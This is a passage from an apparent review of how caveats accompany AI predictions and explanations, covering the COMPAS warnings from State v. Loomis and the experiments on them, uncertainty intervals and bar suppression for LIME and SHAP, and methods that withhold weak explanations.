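Evidence for the other documents is thinner. Sokol and Flach argue that sheets like theirs could have prevented some of LIME's problems, but they didn't test the sheets on users and hoped to revise them from feedback. Partnership on AI also planned to validate its toolsheet later. The tutorials in the two observational studies are discouraging, because many data scientists misunderstood the charts even with the information in front of them. But neither study included a group with no tutorial, which might have done even worse.

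A proper test would randomly assign data scientists to receive a fact sheet, the same warnings placed next to the charts, an irrelevant document of the same length, or nothing. It would need tasks with known answers, such as explaining an X-ray, where the correct first step is to replace the black baseline. Some charts should be sound, so that people who distrust everything don't score well. The researchers should also record who opens the document and check some weeks later whether anyone still uses it.

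Such a test would have to be large. Suppose a sheet raised the share of people who notice a planted fault from 25%, the rate in the census notebooks, to 40%. With one fault per person, the test would need about 150 people in each group to have an 80% chance of detecting the improvement.

Even a sheet that works well for its readers might achieve little, because the people who most need it may never open it. Someone who trusts a package because it is popular has little reason to look for a list of its faults. Suppose 60% of data scientists make a certain mistake, the sheet halves that rate among those who read it, and one in five reads it. The overall rate falls only from 60% to 54%. It would fall less if the readers were mainly people who rarely made the mistake anyway.

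In the Titanic study, the novices spent longer on the tutorial than the experts did, so inexperienced people may well read a document they are given. The novices still relied too heavily on SHAP. A warning in the software would reach more people than one on a separate website, but it wouldn't guarantee that they understood it.

Ines is even less likely to benefit directly from the sheet, since the lender would have no reason to send it to her and she would struggle to use it. She could still benefit if someone at the lender used it to write a better letter. Collaris thinks data scientists should check explanations before passing them on to people with less knowledge of the field.

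Sokol and Flach also intend their template as a checklist for designers, and this use may be the best answer to the objection. A lender that had to fill in the actionability row would need to ask what happens when an applicant changes jobs. It could then correct the program or the letter, and Ines would benefit without reading about the method. To test this use, researchers could count the faults that designers find and fix with and without the checklist.

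## The warning on risk scores in Wisconsin courts

Researchers have barely tested fact sheets for explanation methods, but they have run experiments on a written caveat that a court made compulsory. Since 2016, any report that gives a Wisconsin sentencing judge a COMPAS risk score must also list the score's limitations. COMPAS predicts whether a defendant will commit another crime, so the caveat concerns a prediction rather than an explanation. It is still relevant to explanations because the court assumed, like anyone who prints a note under a SHAP chart, that people who read about a number's limits will give the number the right weight.

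### Loomis's sentence

Prosecutors accused Eric Loomis of driving the car in a drive-by shooting. He denied it and pleaded guilty only to attempting to flee a traffic officer and driving a car without its owner's consent. The judge ordered a presentence report, which included a COMPAS assessment. The company Northpointe designed COMPAS to help corrections staff supervise offenders and plan their treatment. The assessment draws on the defendant's criminal file and an interview. It shows the risks of reoffending before trial, reoffending in general and violent reoffending as three bars, each on a scale of 1 to 10.

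Northpointe keeps the calculation secret. Attempts to reconstruct it suggest that it is close to a weighted sum of the inputs, according to *Man and Machine* (Dyevre and Shahvaroughi, 2026), a review of research on AI and judges. *Man and Machine* also cites an earlier review of six pretrial tools, including COMPAS. Given one defendant who got into further trouble and one who did not, these tools would give the first a higher score 64% to 73% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing.

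Loomis's three risk scores were all high. The same report contained a caution from the Department of Corrections against using risk scores to decide how harsh a sentence should be or whether someone goes to prison. The prosecutor urged the judge to use the scores anyway. The judge cited the risk assessment, along with the seriousness of the crime and Loomis's history, when he ruled out probation, even though the caution covered that decision. He sentenced Loomis to six years, according to Route Fifty's *A Popular Algorithm Is No Better at Predicting Crimes Than Random People* (2018).

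Loomis argued that using the score violated his right to due process. He said he couldn't check its accuracy because the calculation was secret. He also objected that the score described how groups of people behave, although he had a right to an individual sentence, and that it took his gender into account. An expert witness added that the sentencing court did not know whether COMPAS had compared Loomis with people from Wisconsin, New York or California.

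In *State v. Loomis*, Justice Bradley (2016), writing for the Wisconsin Supreme Court, rejected all three of Loomis's arguments against the use of his COMPAS score. The court reasoned that Loomis could at least check the 21 questions and answers about his record that came with the score, such as his 12 earlier arrests. It found that including gender made the predictions more accurate for both men and women. It also held that judges could use group data as long as they weighed other factors, and noted that the sentencing judge had said the sentence would have been the same without COMPAS.

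### What the court ordered

The court allowed judges to consider the scores but limited how they may do so. A judge may not use a score to decide whether to imprison someone or for how long, and may not treat it as the deciding factor in whether someone can live safely in the community under supervision. The judge must also explain which other factors independently support the sentence. Every presentence report with a COMPAS score has to set out the limits on its use, together with five cautions:

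| Caution | What a judge would still have to find out |
|---|---|
| Northpointe has invoked trade secrecy to avoid disclosing how COMPAS weighs factors or calculates scores. | Which facts about this defendant raised the score |
| The scores rest on group data, so they identify groups of high-risk offenders and not a particular high-risk individual. | Whether this defendant differs from others with the same score |
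| Some studies have raised questions about whether COMPAS disproportionately rates minority offenders as higher risk. | How large the error is, and whether it affects this score |
| COMPAS compares defendants with a national sample, nobody has yet validated it for Wisconsin, and such tools need constant monitoring and adjustment as populations change. | Whether scores in Wisconsin run too high or too low |
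| Northpointe developed COMPAS for decisions about treatment, supervision and parole, and not for sentencing. | Which parts of a sentence the score may inform |

The trade-secrecy caution is the most relevant to explanations, since it is in effect a notice that the judge isn't getting one. The caution about groups applies to every prediction made from data, including an insurer's estimate of how likely a young driver is to crash, so it gives a judge no reason to doubt one score more than another.

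The caution about minorities refers to evidence but leaves out the numbers. The news organisation ProPublica had found that COMPAS falsely labelled black defendants as future criminals at twice the rate of white defendants, though Northpointe disputed the analysis. A judge who reads only that studies "have raised questions" can't tell whether to adjust a score slightly or ignore it.

The caution about sentencing is easier to follow because it concerns what the score should be used for. COMPAS estimates risk, but a sentence also serves to punish and deter, so a judge can ignore the score when deciding how long a prison term the crime deserves. However, the court blurred this limit by allowing judges to use low scores to divert people from prison while forbidding them to use scores to decide who goes there. These are the same decision, since a judge who keeps low scorers out of prison will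 imprison a larger share of high scorers than of low scorers.

The justices expected the list of cautions to change. If someone validated COMPAS for Wisconsin, for example, the report would need to drop the caution that no one had done so, or describe the result. Two justices also wrote separate opinions. Chief Justice Roggensack stressed that judges may consider a score but may not rely on it, a distinction that would be hard to verify from the sentence a judge imposed. Justice Abrahamson wanted judges to assess the tool's strengths and weaknesses on the record in each case. She noted that when the court asked the lawyers how COMPAS worked, they had few answers.

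Critics doubted from the start that the warning would work. EPIC's *Wisconsin Supreme Court Upholds Use of Sentencing Algorithms, But Recognizes Risks* (2016) quoted the law professor Danielle Citron, who warned that people tend to rely on automated decisions even when they suspect a malfunction. The Harvard Law Review's comment on the case, *State v. Loomis* (2017), pointed out that when courts approve the tools, they signal to judges that the tools are reliable. If so, the court's approval may have influenced judges more than its warning did.

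### The warnings tested on people with jury experience

Five years after the ruling, Engel and Grgić-Hlača (2021), in *Machine advice with a warning about machine limitations*, tested the court's solution. They asked 878 Americans with jury experience to decide on bail in fifty past cases. The researchers knew which defendants had reoffended within two years, so they could check whether the warnings helped people identify them. They then varied the warning and the task, with the results listed in Max Planck Law's *Machine Advice with a Warning about Machine Limitations*:

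| Version | Result |
|---|---|
| The court's warnings | Changed estimates of risk and confidence, but not bail decisions. People did not get better at identifying who reoffended. |
| Warnings in plain language | Essentially the same |
| Added information that machine predictions have low accuracy | Essentially the same |
| No decision before seeing the prediction | Bail decisions still unaffected |
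| More cases of violent crime, with predictions of general or violent crime | No change in the results |
| Feedback, and payment for correct answers | A small, weakly significant effect |
| Feedback, payment and strong graphical warnings | A significant effect. People followed the advice less, especially when it was closer to the truth. |

A warning can change people's risk estimates without changing any of their bail decisions, because a bail decision is a yes or no. Suppose a participant detains anyone whose risk she puts at 50% or more. If a warning lowers one of her estimates from 70% to 62%, she still detains that defendant. If her estimates were spread evenly from 0% to 100% and the warning lowered them all by five points, only about one decision in twenty would change.

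The predictions may also have influenced people too little for a warning to make much difference. In an earlier experiment, reported in *Human Decision Making with Machine Assistance* (2019), Grgić-Hlača, Engel and Gummadi asked people to predict whether defendants would reoffend, then showed them a computer's prediction and let them answer again. People changed their answers in 7% of cases, according to Dyevre and Shahvaroughi. If the predictions had as little influence in the later experiment, even a warning that made everyone ignore them could have changed only about 7% of decisions. However, people may be reluctant to change an answer they have already given, so it matters that the warnings also made no difference to bail decisions in the version of the later experiment where participants saw the prediction before deciding.

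The most troubling result came from the graphical warnings. They were the only version that clearly affected behaviour, and they made people discard good advice more than bad advice.

### One sentence of the warning, and the pull of a number

A smaller experiment, published in 2019, tested a single sentence from the court's list. The researchers paid 225 American online workers to judge 40 real defendants from Broward County, Florida, and offered a bonus to anyone who got more than 65% right. A third of the workers saw a short profile of each defendant with age, sex, race, charge and record. Another third also saw the COMPAS score. The rest saw the score and, below it, the caution that some studies had questioned whether COMPAS disproportionately rates minority offenders as higher risk.

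| What people saw | Correct predictions |
|---|---|
| Profile only | 54.2% |
| Profile and score | 51.0% |
| Profile, score and caution | 53.5% |
| COMPAS on its own | 65.0% |

None of the differences between the three groups was statistically significant. People did no better with the score than without it, although they would have gained more than ten percentage points by copying it. When asked afterwards how they had used the scores, they described ignoring them, relying on them, starting from them or checking their own answers against them, but nobody mentioned the caution.

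This is weaker evidence against warnings than it looks. The caution raised accuracy by 2.5 points compared with the score alone (p = 0.15), which implies a 95% confidence interval from about −1 to +6 points. A six-point gain would easily justify adding a sentence. Overall accuracy is also an odd way to judge this caution, which concerns who is affected by the errors. If readers had responded by wrongly detaining fewer black defendants and wrongly releasing more, accuracy might not have changed. The experiment also did not include the other four cautions or the limits on use.

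In a second experiment, the researchers showed one group COMPAS scores lowered by three points and another group scores raised by three, keeping all scores between 0 and 10. For the same 40 defendants, participants gave an average risk rating of 3.88 when they saw the low scores and 5.96 when they saw the high ones (p < 0.0001). The displayed scores differed by at most six points, so participants' ratings moved by at least a third as much.

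Psychologists call this anchoring. People start from a number they have just seen and adjust too little. In 2006, Birte Englich, Thomas Mussweiler and Fritz Strack had judges roll loaded dice before sentencing an imaginary shoplifter. Judges who rolled a high number gave eight months on average, compared with five for those who rolled a low one. If a dice roll can change a sentence, a number may still influence people who know it is unreliable. But nobody in the experiment with altered scores saw a warning, so it can't show how much a warning would reduce the scores' influence.

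### General and case-specific warnings

People often skim disclaimers, which may be why participants in the 225-person experiment didn't mention the caution. But skimming can't fully explain this, because Engel and Grgić-Hlača found that the court's warnings changed risk estimates and confidence, so their participants must have read them. Putting the warnings in plain language made little difference, so difficult wording wasn't the main obstacle either.

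A more basic problem is that the court's warning is the same for every defendant. A judge who reads it is in the same position as the loan officer who knew only an error rate. To act on it, she needs her own test for which scores to doubt, and the obvious one is whether a score agrees with what she already thinks. People's use of that test may explain why the graphical warnings backfired. The invented table below uses roughly the accuracy rates from the 225-person experiment and assumes that people and COMPAS tend to be wrong about the same defendants.

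| Of 100 defendants | Person's own view is right | Person's own view is wrong |
|---|---|---|
| COMPAS is right | 44 | 21 |
| COMPAS is wrong | 10 | 25 |

A warning can change a person's answer only where she disagrees with the score. If the warning leads her to trust her own judgment in all those cases, she rejects 21 of the 65 correct scores (32%) and 10 of the 35 incorrect ones (29%). She still accepts the other 25 incorrect scores because they match her own judgment. Her accuracy is then 54%, compared with the 65% she would get by following COMPAS.

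A case-specific warning differs from one file to the next, and even a crude version carries information that a general one lacks. Grgić-Hlača and colleagues told participants that their program was right for 68% of defendants. For the 50 defendants in the experiment, the figures they report imply the following split:

| The program's prediction | Right | Wrong | Share wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| Will reoffend (18 people) | 15 | 3 | 17% |
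| Will not reoffend (32 people) | 23 | 9 | 28% |

In this sample, the program's predictions that someone would not reoffend were wrong more often than its predictions that someone would. Participants could not have known that from the 68% figure, and the advice made them predict slightly less reoffending. A note beside each prediction of no reoffending, giving the error rate for such predictions, would have shown participants which predictions to doubt more.

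A warning could be far more specific than that. With invented figures, a presentence report might contain this note:

> In Wisconsin, 55 of every 100 people with this score were arrested again within two years. The score would fall from 8 to 6 if we left out the defendant's arrests before age 20. COMPAS has no information about the job he started in March.

A judge could use each sentence. If the early arrests were for trivial offences, or if the job looks secure, she has a reason to discount this score in particular. But the middle sentence is itself a counterfactual explanation, like the ones Ines received. Someone would have to run COMPAS again to produce it, which Northpointe's secrecy makes difficult, and the explanation could mislead in its own ways.

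The court had part of such a warning available. Bradley's opinion quotes guidance from the Department of Corrections that staff should expect to disagree with a score in about 10% of cases because of aggravating or mitigating circumstances that the tool does not consider. A reader can at least look for such circumstances. The justices said they expected judges to use the same discretion, but they left the guidance out of the five cautions.

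Another approach is to withhold advice instead of adding warnings to it. Noti and Chen (2022), in *Learning When to Advise Human Decision Makers*, designed a system that offers a prediction only when it is likely to improve the person's decision. The person would then have fewer bad predictions to detect, though the system can withhold only the ones it can anticipate.

### What judges and lawyers do

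None of the participants in the warning experiments had to sentence anyone. They read a few lines about each defendant, heard no lawyer argue about the score, and faced no consequences if they were wrong. Grgić-Hlača and colleagues defend using lay people on the grounds that judges differ in their experience, local rules and familiarity with such tools, which makes the effect of the advice harder to isolate. That is a good reason for the design, but it doesn't show that the results apply to judges. Judges also see the same warning repeatedly, so they might come to understand it better than someone who reads it once, or they might stop noticing it.

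The bail task also leaves out the Wisconsin court's clearest instructions, which concerned sentencing. Bail decisions are supposed to depend on risk, which COMPAS predicts, but a sentencing judge must not let a risk score influence the length of the punishment. Those instructions might work better than the other cautions, but neither experiment tested them in a sentencing decision.

Newer research covers professionals, but not how they respond to warnings. Kennedy, Tiede and colleagues (2025), in *Law Enforcement and Legal Professionals’ Trust in Algorithms*, surveyed 1,019 people with experience in law or policing, including lawyers, paralegals, police and about 29 judges. Participants estimated how likely eight defendants were to commit another felony. They then received advice attributed to an algorithm, an experienced judge or a survey of people like themselves, and could revise their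 estimates. The advice was the same whichever source was named.

The researchers measured how far each person moved towards the advice. Someone who first says 40%, hears 60% and settles on 45% has moved a quarter of the way, so the advice has a weight of 0.25. Most people trusted themselves more than any adviser, but they gave the algorithm about 6% more weight than the judge. Many had said they were sceptical of algorithms. One distrusted the advice because "I have no idea what it's calculating", essentially the court's caution about secrecy, but still gave it more weight than average. A professional can therefore believe what a warning is meant to teach and still rely on the number.

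An earlier survey of the general public had also found that people gave about 6% more weight to the algorithm's advice than to the judge's. This is somewhat reassuring about the use of lay samples, at least for studying how people treat advice from different sources. But the survey included so few judges that we can conclude little about judges from it.

Studies of courtrooms suggest that the warning may address a smaller problem than the justices feared. Dyevre and Shahvaroughi conclude that judges often override risk tools and show little sign of relying on them too much. In the first randomised field trial, with 1,891 cases, judges who saw recommendations from a tool called the Public Safety Assessment followed them 70% of the time. These judges' rates of wrongly predicting reoffending and of wrongly predicting good behaviour did not differ significantly from those of judges without recommendations.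 In Virginia, a sentencing tool's influence declined over the years.

A warning that encourages more overrides could therefore do harm, depending on who overrides and why. In one study of 62 judges, some made better decisions than the algorithm's recommendations. They were less likely to release people with violent charges or aggravating circumstances. The judges who did worse tended to jail people with out-of-state addresses, which predicted little. In Virginia, black defendants tended to receive longer sentences when judges departed from the tool's advice. If Wisconsin's judges behaved the same way, a warning about racial bias in the score could lead them to rely more on judgments that treat black defendants worse.

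Effects can also be larger in marginal cases than a modest average suggests. Albright (2025) used a natural experiment in which bail judges received algorithmic recommendations in some cases and not in others. Lenient recommendations increased lenient decisions by 30–40% in marginal cases. Albright thinks this may be because a mistake is less damaging to a judge who can point to the algorithm if a released defendant commits a crime.

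A warning that a risk score is unreliable might make it harder for a judge who has read it to blame the score for a bad decision. This could make judges think harder about each score, or it could just make them more cautious about releasing people. Experiments with online volunteers can't show which, because volunteers don't have careers at stake. Abrahamson's proposal would apply the same pressure more directly by making judges write down what a tool's weaknesses mean for the defendant in front of them. This would make the warning specific to each case, unless judges began copying the same paragraph into every decision.

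## Showing the uncertainty of an explanation, or removing it

The Wisconsin warning was the same for every defendant, so judges could not learn from it which scores to doubt. A caveat on a feature attribution can be more specific, because a program can calculate a separate margin of error for each bar in the chart. *Show or Suppress?* (Wang, Zhang and Lim, 2021) tested two ways of using these margins: printing them beside the bars, and shrinking the most uncertain bars, which leaves less uncertainty to report.

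### How a measurement error reaches the chart

Wang and colleagues studied errors in the inputs, such as a faulty sensor reading. Suppose Nadia's lender estimates from her bank statements that she earns $20,000, give or take $3,000, and uses 60% of her card limit, give or take four percentage points. Her income bar of −2 could then be from −5 to +1, so the lender can't be sure that her income counted against her. Her card-use bar of −9 could be from −11 to −7, which is still clearly negative.

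Nadia's margins are easy to work out because her score is a simple sum. For a model that nobody can read, a program can find them by sampling:

1. Draw a possible true value for the uncertain input.
2. Compute the attribution for that value.
3. Repeat this many times.
4. Report the range that contains 90% of the results.

If the two errors are independent, margins of ±3 and ±2 combine to about ±3.6 for the whole score, rather than ±5, because the errors sometimes cancel. This puzzled one of the people Wang and colleagues interviewed.

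The uncertainty in this explanation comes from the data. Perfect measurements would remove it, even if the lender had chosen the wrong comparison group for its chart.

### Shrinking the uncertain bars

Some people cope badly with uncertainty and ignore or deny it. For them, Wang and colleagues added a penalty to the quantity that LIME minimises when it fits its straight line:

λ × Σ (σᵢ × *w*ᵢ)²

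Here *w*ᵢ is the slope that LIME gives to input *i*, σᵢ is the typical size of that input's measurement error, and λ sets the strength of the penalty. The product σᵢ × *w*ᵢ is how far the error typically moves the bar, so the penalty favors smaller slopes for uncertain inputs.

In the simplest case, the weights of LIME's copies add up to 1, and an input varies among the copies independently of the other inputs, with variance *v*. If LIME would normally give that input a slope of *b*, it now gives *b* × *v* / (*v* + λσ²). The slope halves when λσ² equals *v*, and stays the same when the input has no error.

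The paper's main example is a model that predicts a red wine's quality, on a scale from 0 to 100, from five chemical properties. Each bar in the explanation shows how far a property moved one wine's score from the average.

| Property | Uncertainty of the reading | Usual attribution | After suppression |
|---|---|---|---|
| Alcohol | ±1.0 percentage point | +2.5 | +1.3 |
| Vinegar taint | ±0.2 grams per litre | −1.2 | −0.5 |
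| pH | none | −0.4 | −0.3 |
| Sulphates | none | +0.5 | +0.7 |
| Sulphur dioxide | none | +0.9 | +1.4 |
| Total | | +2.3 | +2.6 |

Suppression cuts alcohol's attribution almost in half and moves some of the credit to other properties, so the total stays close to what it was. Sulphur dioxide now has the longest bar, although its measured value and the model's use of alcohol have not changed. A reader looking for the main reason for this wine's score would get a different answer.

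Wang and colleagues also built a version that applies the penalty while training the model. The resulting model actually depends less on uncertain inputs, so a shorter bar describes it correctly. But this method requires access to the training process, and their studies with people used only the version that changes the chart.

Wang and colleagues first ran a simulation on a public dataset of 1,599 wines. They created 150 noisy versions of each test wine and compared the explanation's output for these versions with the model's output for the original reading. Suppression often brought the two outputs closer, especially where ordinary LIME had fitted the model poorly. They call this an improvement in expected faithfulness.

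The name is misleading, because the measure gives better scores to explanations that noise doesn't change. Suppose a model only returns the alcohol reading. If an explanation has a slope of *w* and is adjusted to be right for the original reading, then for a noisy reading it will be wrong by *w* times the error in that reading. It scores best when *w* is zero, but that explanation would show alcohol as irrelevant to a model that uses nothing else. The simulation is good evidence that suppressed explanations are steadier, but it doesn't show that they describe the model better.

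### What people did with the charts

The 12 interviewees came from a university mailing list and played quality inspectors who had to accept any wine they thought deserved more than 50 points. Each tried three of four charts: a plain one, one with margins of error, one with suppressed bars, and one with suppressed bars and the remaining margins of error.

Many participants said the margins helped them understand the system, for example by showing where the uncertainty of the overall score came from. But they used the margins in very different ways. Two people subtracted them from the score to be safe, while another added one because a borderline wine had a chance of passing. One participant became less sure of the score after seeing a margin on each bar, although these margins only broke down an uncertainty already on the screen.

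Another interviewee used a margin to move her estimate of the score towards what she already believed. She had read in a background sheet that low vinegar taint improves a wine, but the attribution for low vinegar taint in this wine was −0.1, with a margin of 1.0. She decided that the true value must be positive and raised her estimate by a point. If the errors follow a bell curve, the attribution had about a 43% chance of being above zero but only a 5% chance of reaching +0.9, the value she had in effect assumed. Someone who believed the opposite could have used the same margin to lower the estimate by a point.

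For the quantitative study, Wang and colleagues analysed data from 131 online workers. Each worker judged 15 wines with each of two displays, assigned at random from the four charts and a display with no explanation. They printed the margins as numbers because many people in a pilot had struggled to read plots of the full distribution. The workers rated their trust and confidence on a scale from −3 to +3.

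| | Plain chart | Margins shown | Bars suppressed | Bars suppressed, margins shown |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Correct decisions (of 15) | 12.6 | 12.0 | 13.9 | 13.6 |
| Seconds per wine | 15.3 | 18.3 | no significant change | no significant change |
| Trust in the system | 1.35 | no significant change | 1.92 | 1.87 |
| Confidence in own decisions | 1.22 | no significant change | 1.74 | no significant change |

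Showing the margins made people about 20% slower and did not improve their decisions. The evidence that the margins helped people understand the system comes from the interviews, since the larger study did not test understanding. Suppression alone significantly increased correct decisions, trust and confidence compared with the plain chart.

The researchers used "decision quality" only for how close people's own estimates came to the wine's true score. Their estimates were off by about 7.2 points with suppressed bars and 8.1 with the margins shown, but neither result differed significantly from that of the plain chart. The case that suppression improves decisions therefore depends on the accept-or-reject choices.

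An exploratory analysis suggests that the people who benefited from suppressed bars were those who disliked uncertainty. They rated their confidence at only 0.64 with the plain chart, but at 1.86 with suppressed bars. People who tolerated uncertainty already rated theirs at 1.81 with the plain chart.

### Whether suppression earns too much trust

The researchers had told participants that the system might be wrong, but it put every wine in the study on the correct side of the 50-point line. Anyone who followed it more closely was therefore bound to do better. If people had followed wrong predictions as often as they followed right ones, then on 15 wines that the system misjudged, they would have made 2.4 correct decisions with the plain chart and only 1.1 with suppressed bars. Wang and colleagues expect suppressed explanations to lead to inappropriate trust in wrong predictions, but they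 left this for later research.

Two interviewees trusted the suppressed charts for poor reasons. One no longer paid much attention to the uncertain readings: "I just assume the system already accounts for it." Another thought suppression would eliminate the uncertainty in the measurements and make the score more accurate. But suppression left the alcohol reading as uncertain as before, and the model just as sensitive to it. A third was more careful and wanted only mild suppression, because she didn't know whether the new values were any good.

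Suppression therefore removes one caveat but requires another, such as "We shortened the alcohol bar because our reading is unreliable. The model still depends on alcohol as much as before." People in the study could hover over the chart to see the original bars. Wang and colleagues recommend going further by making the unsuppressed chart the main one and offering the suppressed version as a supplement, with a reminder that the two differ.

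A lender could often avoid the choice. If Nadia's income bar might be anything from −5 to +1, the obvious response is to ask her for a payslip.

### Intervals for LIME and SHAP

Even with perfect readings, LIME's bars change a little from run to run because it generates its copies at random. *Reliable Post hoc Explanations* (Slack, Hilgard and colleagues, 2020) introduces BayesLIME and BayesSHAP, which put an interval around each bar to show how much it could vary.

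Both methods treat the model's output for each copy as a weighted sum of the inputs plus a random error, and allow larger errors for copies with less weight. They then use Bayes' rule to calculate how probable different values of each bar are, given those outputs. The centre of the resulting distribution is the ordinary LIME or SHAP value, and the middle 95% is called a credible interval. Using four times as many copies makes the interval about half as wide.

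In one example about a criminal defendant, the intervals overlapped when the program used 100 copies, so nobody could tell which input mattered most. With 2,000 copies, the defendant's sex clearly mattered most. The methods can also estimate in advance how many more copies an explanation needs. For pictures of a handwritten 4, the estimates ranged from 200 to 20,000 at the stricter levels of certainty, so using a fixed number would waste time on some pictures and give unreliable explanations for others.

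Slack and colleagues checked the intervals by computing each explanation again with 10,000 copies and treating the result as the true value. Across 13 sets of cases, the 95% intervals from 100 copies contained this value 91% to 97% of the time for BayesLIME and 88% to 98% for BayesSHAP, which is close to the intended 95%. But the "true" value here is only what the same method gives with more copies.

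An explanation can look increasingly precise to a reader while its interval never includes the model's slope at the point being explained. For the V-shaped model *f*(*x*) = |*x*|, the slope at *x* = 0.5 is 1, but a line fitted from −1.5 to 2.5 has a slope of 0.37. With 100 altered copies of the input, the 95% interval would run from about 0.28 to 0.46. With 10,000, it would run from 0.36 to 0.38. Slack and colleagues proved that, in general, the interval shrinks to nothing as the number of copies grows, while the mismatch between the straight line and the model remains. Their methods estimate that mismatch separately, so an interface could display it too.

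SHAP has the same problem. In the example of the bank account and the debit card, the interventional and conditional attributions differed even though both were exact. An interval for sampling error would have zero width, but a reader who didn't know which calculation the bank had used could still misread the values. Alice's explanations conflicted because new comparison records were drawn, so a program that keeps the same records throughout would also miss the cause of the conflict.

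The intervals can also be too narrow. *Confidence Is Not a Promise* (2026) reports a test of 90% intervals for the effects of single words, using a model whose probabilities had been rounded to two decimals. The intervals contained the exact value only 55% to 72% of the time, depending on the type of effect. Commercial services may well round their outputs like this, and a user could not tell from the interval that it was too narrow.

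Other researchers have built intervals for other sources of uncertainty. *Interval-valued SHAP in Tree-Based Models* (2026) shows how to calculate how far the bars could move if the training data had contained a few more records. *But Are You Sure?* addresses the larger problem that two almost equally good models can have very different explanations. Its method produces a set of explanations that very probably includes the one for the best model.

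| What might have been different | Question that the interval answers |
|---|---|
| The reading of an input | Would the bar change if we measured again? |
| The random copies | Would it change if we ran the explanation method again? |
| A few training records | Would it change if we updated the model slightly? |
| The choice among similarly good models | Would it change if we had trained another model that works about as well? |

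Nadia's income bar could have a different interval for each row, but she couldn't learn from any of them whether she should have received a counterfactual instead. A caveat of "−2, plus or minus 3" is incomplete without the source of the 3. Even specialists need to know the source. In a test of *FINCH* (2025), a tool for showing how inputs interact, one participant mistook the explanation's uncertainty for the uncertainty of the model's prediction, although all the participants had extensive experience with machine learning.

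Nobody has shown that BayesLIME's intervals help people. Slack and colleagues ran a study with 31 people, mostly students and researchers with a background in computer science, but the participants never saw an interval. They tried to recognise handwritten digits whose most important parts, according to an explanation, had been hidden. People made more mistakes when the explanation had been chosen using BayesLIME's estimate of its own error (30.7%) than when it had been chosen using LIME's usual measure of fit (25.7%). This suggests that developers can use the estimate to choose better explanations. A reader shown an interval might still ignore it or misuse it as the wine inspector did.

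### Uncertainty that belongs to the prediction

Far more experiments show people the uncertainty of a prediction than of an explanation. An interface can express a prediction's uncertainty as confidence ("the system is 80% confident") or as a frequency ("the system was right in 160 of 200 cases"). A model that reports 80% confidence may be right only 65% of the time, whereas a frequency is a record someone can check. Frequencies would suit explanations too, as in "income was the main reason in eight of our ten runs", but experiments on predictions can't show whether readers would use such a sentence well.

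Adding a picture of a system's uncertainty to its accuracy figures may not increase people's satisfaction or trust. Newen, Bodemer and colleagues (2025), in *Uncertainty Awareness and Trust in Explainable AI*, asked 196 people to evaluate systems that recognise handwritten digits. About half saw only accuracy figures. The others also saw a map of the whole dataset that marked which digits each system was certain or uncertain about, with some examples. The map made no significant difference to satisfaction (p = 0.25) or to trust in the explanation (p = 0.65). The group with the map reported slightly more mistrust, but this difference was not significant at the usual threshold (p = 0.07).

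People who saw the maps trusted one system more than another with the same accuracy. Newen and colleagues take this as evidence that the map supports calibration, because the preferred system was uncertain about badly written digits, as it should be. But that system also had fewer uncertain digits overall. When asked how they had decided, 36 people said they looked at the number of certain or uncertain points, and 29 said they checked whether the labels made sense for the examples. Anyone who only counts points would most prefer a system that is certain about everything, even when it is wrong.

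Studies with professionals give little reason to expect more from uncertainty figures alone. In *Communicating Uncertainty in AI-Supported Nurse Scheduling* (2026), people were less confident in their decisions when a forecast came with its uncertainty (p = 0.011). But their confidence was not significantly related to how well they did the task, so the drop is little evidence of whether the display helped. *Explainable Uncertainty Estimation for Reliable Medical AI* (2026) describes a test in which five medical experts classified blood cells. They agreed with the model in 12 of the 30 responses where it was wrong, despite seeing its uncertainty scores. However, the researchers had chosen half of these cases because the model was wrong and its uncertainty was low, so trusting the scores would have led an expert to the wrong answer.

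### Withholding weak explanations

A system could withhold a poor explanation instead of attaching a caveat to it. *Knowing What You Cannot Explain* (Stradiotti, Teso and colleagues, 2025) proposes REX, a method that scores each explanation's quality. If the score falls below a threshold, REX withholds both the explanation and the prediction, and passes the case to a person. A lender can't lawfully refuse Nadia without giving her reasons, so under REX a loan officer would decide her application if the explanation scored too low.

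Many systems already set aside cases when the model is unsure of its prediction, but this is a poor way to catch bad explanations. REX therefore learns from explanations that people have rated and from measurements of how faithful and stable each explanation is. To test it on real ratings, Stradiotti and colleagues used a model that estimates how likely a football shot is to become a goal. They collected five ratings from people who knew the sport for each of 1,050 SHAP explanations.

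REX would score an explanation that people had rated as good above one they had rated as poor 64% of the time. Scoring by the model's confidence would do so only 46% of the time, which is no better than chance. On a medical dataset about sleep, where the researchers simulated the ratings, the figure for confidence was 24%, so more confident predictions tended to have worse explanations. These results support Hwang and colleagues' earlier finding that a confident prediction can have an unstable explanation. They also show that REX would still fail to filter out many poor explanations.

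A more serious problem is that the football fans rated plausibility, meaning whether an explanation made sense to them, and a faithful explanation of a bad model often makes no sense. Ribeiro and colleagues could tell that the classifier had learned the wrong thing because LIME's bars showed "Posting" and "Host" as evidence of atheism, which looked absurd. A filter trained on such ratings might hide the explanations that expose a fault. Passing the case to a loan officer protects the applicant, but someone responsible for the model should still see what the filter removed.

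Repairing a weak explanation avoids this loss. *Selective Explanations* (Monteiro Paes, Wei and Calmon, 2024) presents a system for fast methods that use a second model to predict attributions instead of computing them in full. The system detects when a predicted attribution is probably poor and improves it, and the operator chooses what share of cases to improve. This can fix errors caused by the shortcut, but extra computing can't make an attribution measure something outside its scope.

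A system can also decide what to show based on the user instead of the explanation. *Adjust for Trust* (2025) gave people with high trust reasons why the prediction might be wrong, and people with low trust reasons in its favour. This reduced inappropriate reliance in almost all the settings tested. But this approach addresses trust in the prediction, so a person with low trust could still receive an unreliable supporting explanation.

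Users may not welcome explanations that appear only some of the time. In *Less or More* (2025), a study of explanations on very small devices, participants preferred to have explanations always on rather than let the system choose when to show them. A system that withholds an explanation could at least tell people why, for instance that a person is reviewing the case because the program could not explain its answer reliably. Stradiotti and colleagues did not test how people would respond to such a caveat about the explanation.

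## Telling users a skin-cancer classifier's limits before they start

A caveat can also come during onboarding, before the first prediction. *Exploring Trust Calibration in XAI* tested such a caveat. In October 2025, Ventura and colleagues introduced 418 people in the UK to an AI system that judges photographs of moles. They warned one group that slightly blurring or rotating a photo can change both the system's verdict and the picture that explains it.

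### The panel and the five introductions

The system is a neural network that tries to tell melanoma, a dangerous skin cancer, from harmless moles. Given one photograph of each, it assigns the melanoma a higher score about 95% of the time. Participants saw its output for each photograph as a panel with three parts:

- The melanoma score runs from 0 to 100, and a higher score means that melanoma is more likely.
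- The reliability score, also from 0 to 100, reflects how familiar the photograph is. The program compares it with the most similar training images at each layer of the network. A low score is a reason for caution even when the melanoma score looks decisive.
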